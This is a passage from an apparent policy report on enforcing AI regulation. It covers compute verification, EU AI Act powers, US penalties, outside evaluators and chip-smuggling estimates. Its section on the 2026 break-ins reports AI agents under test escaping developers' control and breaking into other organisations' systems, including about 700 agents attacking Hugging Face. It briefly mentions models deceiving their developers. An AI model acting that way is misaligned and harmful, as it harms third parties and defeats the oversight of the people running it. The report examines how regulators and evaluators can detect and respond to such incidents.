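| Physical inspections and cameras | Usable now | Inspectors need access to the sites |
| Whistleblower schemes and interviews | Usable now | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| Cloud providers' billing records | Already collected | Each provider sees only its own customers |
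| Software that recognises AI training | Works with cooperative operators | Untested against people trying to fool it |
| Security features in current chips | On sale and used in small trials | A capable state could probably break them |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Research | No proven defence against forged records |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Research | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
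| Tamper-resistant operation counters in chips | Research | Up to four years to develop and four more to spread |

Some of the research methods build on existing products. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. The UK's AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools, to test models confidentially using security features in existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, though under favourable conditions.

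Scher and Thiergart estimate that a more ambitious device, which would sit beside a chip and check what it does, would take two to five years to develop. They have low confidence in their estimates, which also assume political determination like that of the United States after the attacks of September 2001. They suggest giving inspectors more access as a simpler alternative. An inspector who can count the chips, install cameras and read the developer's code can do without much of the missing technology. But the developer then has to reveal far more, so the lack of mature technology makes the dispute over trade secrets harder to resolve.

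### Staff, cloud customers and financial records

A training run is harder to keep secret when more people know about it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably omit many who build and maintain data centres. If 287 people knew of a violation and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 per cent. With 22 people, the size of Prime Intellect's team, it would be about 20 per cent.

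The 1 per cent is an assumption, and the reports may not be independent, since a developer could choose loyal staff or frighten the whole workforce. Many contributors might not know about the violation. AI systems that take over engineering work could also reduce the number of people involved.

Inspectors can actively encourage whistleblowing. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told inspectors, so that they can recognise false statements. Regular in-person meetings would make it harder for an employer or government to silence staff, and anonymous reporting and financial rewards would encourage them to come forward. Interviews might also expose inconsistencies in what people say, even if they do not mean to reveal anything. California already protects employees who report serious dangers, but that does not help those whose employers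 are outside the state's jurisdiction.

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, can check their customers much as banks do. They can ask who owns and runs a company and what it wants the chips for. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for identity checks on foreign customers of American providers, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such checks as feasible in the near term.

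Providers could also add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning before the total reaches a legal threshold. At Meta's training speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, so a provider could question the customer at 3.5 million. But providers cannot see what a customer rents elsewhere, and these checks do not apply to companies, including some of the largest developers, that train on their own chips.

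Auditors can look for spending that a company has not explained well. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. At two dollars a chip-hour, 10,000 chips cost about $175 million a year, which is hard to leave out of the accounts, but 100 chips cost less than $2 million, which a large company could easily overlook. Suppliers' records can also help, since data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. Records can be forged, though this is riskier if the people who prepare them might report it.

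### Objections from privacy and trade secrets

A developer's weights and training methods are among its most valuable possessions, and an inspector might steal them or let someone else do so. Shavit proposes letting only a small amount of information leave the trusted chips, such as whether the developer passed. A developer that does not want inspectors in its data centre could send selected chips to a neutral site, after removing the parts that store sensitive data. This is good in principle, but Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order", particularly between rival states. Each side would have to believe the other had not tampered with the equipment.

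Governments may also worry that a list of data centres would give an enemy a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker and colleagues take the risk of misuse within a country more seriously. Some proposed devices could switch chips off as well as monitor them, which would give whoever controls them power over much of the AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. They do not recommend developing better lie detectors for interviews, because governments could misuse them.

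Verification could also let governments loosen some restrictions. American export controls bar whole countries from buying advanced chips, which affects harmless users too. If inspectors could confirm how a buyer used its chips, the United States might allow sales it now forbids.

Checks on small machines would intrude most on ordinary users. Shavit considers monitoring personal computers unacceptable and restricts his method to specialised data-centre chips. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. These restrictions protect most people as long as dangerous abilities require that much computation. But a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP would require inspectors to track groups with 80 chips, and many of those groups would be doing harmless research.

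## What regulators can do to developers they know about

A regulator that has found a violation still has to get the company to stop. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, sets out the standard method, which arranges a regulator's options in a pyramid. Persuasion is at the wide base, where most cases should be resolved. Above it are warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution and, at the top, loss of the company's licence. The regulator starts at the base, moves up if the company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down if the company later cooperates.

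The method suits a regulator that doesn't know why a company broke the rule. If the company misread the law, a conversation takes few resources and is usually enough, while an immediate fine may make its staff less willing to share information. If the company broke the rule because it expected to profit, it will exploit a regulator that only talks.

Persuasion works better when everyone knows what comes after it. But Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a regulator whose only serious sanction is a drastic one will rarely dare to use it, and companies will notice. Take the company from the earlier example, which gains $450 million by breaking a rule and risks a fine of $1.8 billion. Suppose the regulator has discovered the violation and asked for documents, but plans to evaluate the model and issue an order before it imposes the fine. If the company expects the regulator to take each of these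 three further steps with probability r, its expected fine is

r³ × $1.8 billion

When r is 50 per cent, that comes to $225 million, and the company holds out. The company gives in once r passes about 63 per cent. At 80 per cent, the figure is about $920 million. A slow, careful sequence of steps therefore works only if companies expect the regulator to keep going.

### The European powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use four main powers against developers of general-purpose models, acting through its AI Office:

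1. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information. Mondaq, a legal publisher, explains that each request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the possible fines.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or if it suspects a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
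3. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with the law or reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that breaks the rules deliberately or through negligence. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

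The Commission can fine a company without working through the other steps. Refusing an information request, giving a misleading answer or obstructing an evaluation is an offence in itself, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

The fixed sum is the higher of the two for a company with annual turnover below €500 million. A start-up with annual turnover of €10 million could in theory owe more than that in fines, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

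The Act's maximum fine of €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover applies to prohibited practices such as social scoring, not to a frontier developer's safety duties. Some press reports gave this much higher maximum, including The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, which said the fine would depend on the violation. For a company with $60 billion of revenue, the maximum would be $4.2 billion for a prohibited practice and $1.8 billion for a breach of its safety duties.

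If a fifth of such a company's revenue came from Europe, exclusion from the market would cost it about $12 billion in sales a year, far more than the fine. But exclusion would also hurt European firms that had built products on its model, which gives the Commission a reason to hesitate.

### The break-ins of 2026

Several developers lost control of AI agents during tests and training in 2026, and the agents broke into other organisations' systems.

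| Developer | What happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In May, agents misused RubyGems, a site where programmers share code | The Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's role in September, and the company confirmed it |
| OpenAI | In July, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents |
| Anthropic | Models breached three organisations | Anthropic disclosed it at the end of July |
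| Google | A Gemini model entered the systems of three companies | Google disclosed it in September |
| Meta | A model carried out a cyberattack without instructions to do so | Meta disclosed it |

The Hugging Face attack was the largest of these. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

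The RubyGems case took much longer to become public. The organisation that runs the site stopped accepting new users for four days from 12 May and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI said that its agents had only carried out harmless tasks and gathered public information.

Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face attack before disclosing it publicly, and Anthropic did the same for three breaches of its own (Financial Express, *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*). But OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesman confirmed (Euractiv, *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). It is unclear whether this broke the law, because the Act does not make clear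 how serious an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was serious enough but that future incidents may not be.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, admitted in November that she had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, even if it faces a fine for reporting late, so in such cases the duty to monitor models matters more than the duty to report.

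### The first use of the European powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the companies concerned, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

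Some of the questions concerned how companies keep their models safe, including how they protect them, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. The others concerned copyright and the data used in training. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that more than 30 companies had received requests in total. Mondaq, however, reports that the copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies, all of which had failed to publish summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. These accounts could both be roughly right. Mätzler writes that developers of the most capable models received additional questions, so the safety questions probably went to a smaller group.

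The Commission did not publish the names. Regnier explained that these were only "simple requests for information" (translated from TecnoAndroid, *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*). In October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). All the companies that received the safety questions replied, according to Diário de Notícias (*Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*).

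The Commission then concentrated on the break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). This move from voluntary disclosure to formal requests was a small example of the pyramid. On 6 November the AI Office also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which of them happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since.

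On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. By then the Commission had held its powers for four months without announcing an order or fine against a frontier developer.

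That is not necessarily a failure, since a fine of this size needs evidence that will stand up in court. But the early months influence what companies expect later. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers actively, said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Six months from 2 August is early February 2027.

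### Whether the law covers a model still under test

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act did not apply, because Article 2 contains two exemptions for research. Paragraph 6 exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. A company that sells its models would struggle to claim this exemption. Paragraph 8 is more useful to the companies because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market.

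Paragraph 8 has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but a break-in does not fit it well. The Act defines such testing as trying an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to attack Hugging Face.

Commission officials have given different answers about how far the law extends. The Commission said in a statement for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that developers' duties apply from the start of a large pre-training run until the model's retirement. An official quoted by Punto Informatico described a narrower scope, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Regnier has said something similar.

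Under the broader reading, the AI Office could demand better containment before anything went wrong, whereas under the narrower one it would have to wait for an escape and show an effect in Europe. In the autumn, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches had affected any European organisation.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around when a company places something on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

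The Commission's strongest case is probably about the company's conduct rather than the status of one model. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models in Europe and have signed the code of practice, which commits them to reassess risks after a serious incident. Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the model under test was also on sale, the exemption would be even harder to claim. This argument would not work against a company that sold nothing in Europe and lost control of a model it had never released.

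Even if the Commission won that argument, two problems would remain. The RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents happened after the duties took effect in August 2025 but before the Commission could enforce them, so the companies may dispute whether it can fine them for those events. Ordering a company to withdraw a model from the market would also achieve little if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a company can also say it has shut down the offending model and is using another. He suggests that regulators consider specific precautions, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

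Other European laws, including those on cybersecurity and data protection, might fill part of the gap. Compensation is harder to obtain because the EU shelved a proposal that would have made it easier to hold AI developers liable for harm, and under its existing rules on defective products, a manufacturer can argue that the product left its control without its consent.

### Penalties and investigations in the United States

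California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A company with $60 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every nine minutes. Only the state's attorney general can sue to impose the fine. The penalty clause applies only to developers above the law's revenue threshold, so a smaller company that breaks the law by hiding an incident cannot be fined under that clause.

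New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and again only the attorney general can sue. The version first passed set the limits at $10 million and $30 million. Neither state lets victims or campaign groups sue for a breach of its frontier AI law, so enforcement depends on one elected official in each.

A prosecutor might count several violations separately, but it would take hundreds for the penalties to match the $450 million gain in the earlier example. The investigation may worry a company more than the penalties, because it can expose internal documents.

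California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that he was investigating the Hugging Face attack. A coalition of attorneys general from Republican-led states was also examining it, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI разкри нова атака на своя ИИ*, a Bulgarian report based on Politico's coverage. Neither inquiry had led to a publicly known case under SB 53 by early December.

Such a case would not be easy. No report of the attack mentions a death, injury or catastrophe, so Bonta would probably have to rely on the law's provision about models that deceive their developers. That provision applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Bonta might find it simpler to prove that OpenAI had not followed its own published framework, or had made misleading statements about how it managed catastrophic risks. Either would be a violation even if OpenAI did not have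 to report the attack.

An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and it has often used that power against companies that broke public promises about privacy or security. A safety framework is also a public promise, so the FTC could treat a breach as deception without any law on frontier models. But it usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It first obtains an order against the company, which then risks fines if it breaks the order.

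A bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow stronger penalties, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A violation that lasted a year would cost up to $91 million. A daily fine gives a company a good reason to end a continuing violation, such as failing to publish a framework, but it has much less effect on a breach that is over in three days.

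### Staff, access and political will

The AI Office has few people for its task. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The Commission announced 38 more posts at the end of July, as AP reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Later press coverage put the office's total staff at only about 125, though the sources may count different groups. Even if all 38 recruits worked on safety, there would be roughly one specialist for each of the 77 models that forecasters expected above the European threshold by the end of 2026. These specialists must read developers' replies, evaluate models and prepare cases that could go to court against some of the world's richest companies.

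A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the office on general-purpose models (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert about a model, which allows the Commission to request information, run an evaluation or demand measures (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. Most of its members work in universities, so they can more easily point the office to a problem than spend months investigating it.

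The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and is building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Its own tests would make it less dependent on what developers choose to report, but only if it can get the models. It took months to test Anthropic's Mythos, after the American export restrictions described earlier. Article 92 now gives the Commission a legal right to access, but this does not release an American company from an order by its own government. An EU official admitted to AFP that the problem could recur.

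American states have even less access. SB 53 gives California no power to test a model, although the attorney general can demand documents in an investigation. Federal testers see some models before release, but only because the companies agreed.

Political will may be the weakest part of the European system. The same EU official said that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because it depends so heavily on American technology. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under a separate law on digital markets, and President Trump threatened that Europe would pay "a very big price". The fine is evidence that the Commission will penalise a large American company despite such pressure. Withdrawing a leading model that European businesses use every day would be a much bigger step, and companies may reasonably doubt that the Commission would take it.

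### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

Private auditors could do some of the work that regulators lack the staff for. Embedded evaluators go further than ordinary auditors by working inside the company, with continuing access to its models and records. On 12 September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

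The 2026 incidents are a strong reason to have evaluators work inside developers. They happened during internal tests and training, so an evaluator who saw only the finished model would have missed them. METR worked out how many agents had joined the Hugging Face attack, but published its findings more than six weeks later. Someone inside OpenAI with access to the same records might have raised the alarm before Hugging Face did.

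Outside evaluators need access to the most capable models, and they can lose control of them too. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen's list of those responsible for loss-of-control incidents included independent organisations that evaluate models as well as developers. An evaluator's security therefore needs checking as much as a developer's.

A more familiar objection is that the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports problems may lose the contract and put off other clients. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of this arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each factory hired its own auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figure was often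 higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories in that group reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Measuring smoke from a chimney is far simpler than judging whether a company could lose control of an AI model. A second team can check a chimney reading by repeating it, but two competent evaluators might honestly disagree about a model. Randomly assigning evaluators to developers would also be difficult, because few organisations have the skills and a developer would have to trust whichever one it was assigned with its secrets.

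Developers can fund audits without choosing the auditor. A government could charge them a levy and let a public body assign the auditors, set their fees and have other auditors repeat a sample of the tests. Embedded evaluators would need further protection, because working alongside a company's staff every day can make them sympathetic to it. Ayres and Braithwaite had the same worry about government inspectors and suggested giving public-interest groups access to the regulator's information, so that these groups could object to settlements that were too favourable to the company. Rotating the evaluators regularly would also help.

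Evaluators also need the right to tell a regulator what they find without asking the company first. Under the White House Accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the committee is not required to pass on a bad report.

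## Chip export controls as a test of enforcement

Most binding limits on AI developers are too new for anyone to know how well they work. US export controls on AI chips are the main exception. They have applied since October 2022, they restrict something every large training run needs, and smugglers have had years and a lot of money to test them. Prosecutors, journalists and researchers have documented enough of the smuggling to allow a rough estimate of how many chips got through.

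### What the controls forbid and what they leave legal

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to export chips above certain performance levels to China and some other countries. BIS says the controls, which are not safety rules, are meant to limit China's ability to buy or make the advanced chips that matter most for military advantage.

Nvidia responded in 2022 by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market. BIS widened the controls in October 2023, and in April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The US government lifted that restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce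 Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could apparently rent them in another country. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a computing service was not an export because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. This led to displacement, in which restricted activity moves to places the restriction does not reach. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers remotely, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

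A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this business. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. "Significant" starts at the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, that many chips would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the European threshold, so a Chinese company can still rent enough to train a model just below that threshold within a year. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports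 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is an American company.

BIS now claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals, which conflicts with earlier advice that companies relied on. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which raises the same doubt about its powers as the June letter to Anthropic.

The export controls also do not stop Chinese firms from buying chips inside the United States, as Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out in CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*. Some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS News investigation described in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US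 Security Concerns* (2026).

### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. Chips that Chinese companies rented abroad are not included.

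The estimate combines two calculations, one from each end of the trade. One starts with diversion, the movement of export-controlled chips from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one. Epoch AI added up the chips in public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then increased it to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed:

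smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China / share of smuggling detected

The result was about 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The other calculation starts with sellers in China, where trading in these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, most of them handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave about 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

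The first calculation depends heavily on the share of smuggling detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text (and 10 to 60 in a footnote). If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the total would be 1.5 million if investigators and journalists had detected 10 per cent of the trade, 600,000 at 25 per cent, and fewer than 190,000 at 80 per cent. Nobody has measured the true rate. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on its estimates that 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud are detected. These comparisons are reasonable, but server smuggling is a different crime and may be detected at a different rate.

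Two cases, those of Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for nearly 90 per cent of the computing power in the list of allegations. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The list uses the difference between these two numbers. The missing chips were not necessarily smuggled, so Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

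Epoch AI compared its results with two earlier estimates. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated smuggling in 2024 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, extended their estimate to 2025. The table gives the estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
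|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Uses the CNAS estimate | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are closer in number of chips than in computing power. Epoch AI's total for computing power is higher mainly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer, faster models, including large numbers of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2025. The estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement less reassuring. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its resale calculation. Some of the same cases appear in both of Epoch AI's calculations. If the CNAS assumptions about Chinese sellers are wrong, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

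### What the authorities have proved

The largest case concerns servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the company with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, The Indian Express reported. Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The company is not a defendant.

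In his plea, Sun admitted his own part in the scheme. The plea does not prove the case against Liaw, or that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, although other passages suggest prosecutors believe at least half of the total arrived there.

In a separate case, prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer, of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* reported his arrest on three charges. The smuggling is still an allegation, although the headline states it as fact. Lui could face more than 20 years in prison if convicted on all three charges, according to NDTV Profit.

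The largest completed penalty is the $252 million civil penalty that BIS announced in February 2026 against Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million worth of chip-making equipment to China. It accounts for about 60 per cent of the nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures that BIS announced in the year to May 2026 for illegal transfers of chip technology to China.

Megaspeed's case is much less advanced. The Justice Department is investigating, and on 23 November the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Megaspeed says it complies with export law, and no court has found that it smuggled anything.

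Some attempts fail before any chips leave. Gerut describes a case in which prosecutors allege that three people tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million and that a company's compliance checks stopped the purchase. In a Florida case, 400 older A100 chips reached China, but authorities stopped two later shipments of more advanced chips.

### How many shipments a smuggler can afford to lose

Smuggled chips sell for more than they cost. Let c be the cost of a shipment, m the resale price as a multiple of that cost, and s the share of shipments that the authorities seize. If seized goods are the smuggler's only loss, the average profit on a shipment is

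(1 − s) × m × c − c

This is positive as long as

s < 1 − 1/m

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At 1.5 times, smuggling is profitable until the authorities seize one shipment in three, and at 2 times, until they seize one in two. One reported case had a smaller margin. The chips cost about $180 million and sold for $230 million, so seizing 22 per cent of shipments would eliminate the profit.

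Penalties greatly reduce the share of shipments that the authorities must seize to make smuggling unprofitable. If every seizure also led to a fine of twice the value of the goods, the ratio in the Applied Materials case, that share would be about 14 per cent at the lower price and 25 per cent at the higher one. The prospect of prison should lower these figures further. But fines and prison sentences affect only people whom the authorities can reach, which usually excludes buyers in China.

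Seizures also reduce the supply of chips, so Chinese buyers will pay more for those that get through and each successful shipment becomes more profitable. Enforcement can therefore make smuggled chips much more expensive without ending the trade.

The 25 per cent in Epoch AI's calculation is a detection rate, so it is not comparable with these seizure rates. When investigators catch a repeat offender, they may uncover years of earlier shipments, but those chips are already in China. The alleged Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, and prosecutors brought charges almost two and a half years later. David Rybicki, a lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, says most such investigations take years.

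Late detection can still deter smugglers, because they can be punished after the chips are delivered, and it may shut down a supplier that would have moved many more. But it cannot stop a training run that has already finished. Late detection may therefore be enough for a government that mainly wants to punish violations, but a government that wants to keep chips from a developer has to intercept them.

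### Whether the controls have slowed China

Critics who say the controls failed can point to the amount of smuggling. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, smuggled chips gave Chinese buyers about half as much computing power as legally bought and Chinese-made chips combined. A House committee also concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its AI model, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

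Defenders of the controls can point to the price, since a buyer who pays 1.5 to 2 times the normal price gets half to two-thirds as many chips for the same money. Epoch AI's figures also imply that China had less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, even with the smuggled chips. Those figures don't show how much the controls reduced China's share, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. Beijing was also restricting some imports and pushing companies to use Chinese chips.

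There is good evidence that the controls raised costs. They probably slowed Chinese developers too, but it is unclear by how much. DeepSeek estimated that its best model was three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. Such a small gap after four years of controls could mean that they had little effect, but without them there might have been no gap.

Leaky export controls can still help limit a country's total computing power, but a much smaller leak is enough to defeat controls meant to prevent anyone there from training a frontier model. A cluster like the one that trained Llama 3.1 needs only about 2.5 per cent of the chips in Epoch AI's central estimate.

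Government policy can also matter more than smuggling. If the nearly 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved by May 2026 were on average about as fast as the H100, they would have added more computing power than two years of smuggling, and stricter policing would not have made up for that.

Nvidia has long played down the smuggling of its chips. In November 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had found "no diversion" of them to China (Engadget, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). In October 2026 Nvidia called the diversion that authorities and journalists had found insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. But on 3 December Huang told the Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over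 AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a complicated supply chain and denied that Nvidia had broken export law or knowingly diverted chips. He also said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled its chips (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

Even the bottom of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, 290,000 H100-equivalents, would be about a fifth of China's total, so the description of smuggling as a drop in the ocean is hard to defend. Nvidia also argues that smuggling is "a losing proposition", partly because the company refuses to service or support diverted systems. That must reduce their value, but buyers evidently still pay far more than the normal price.

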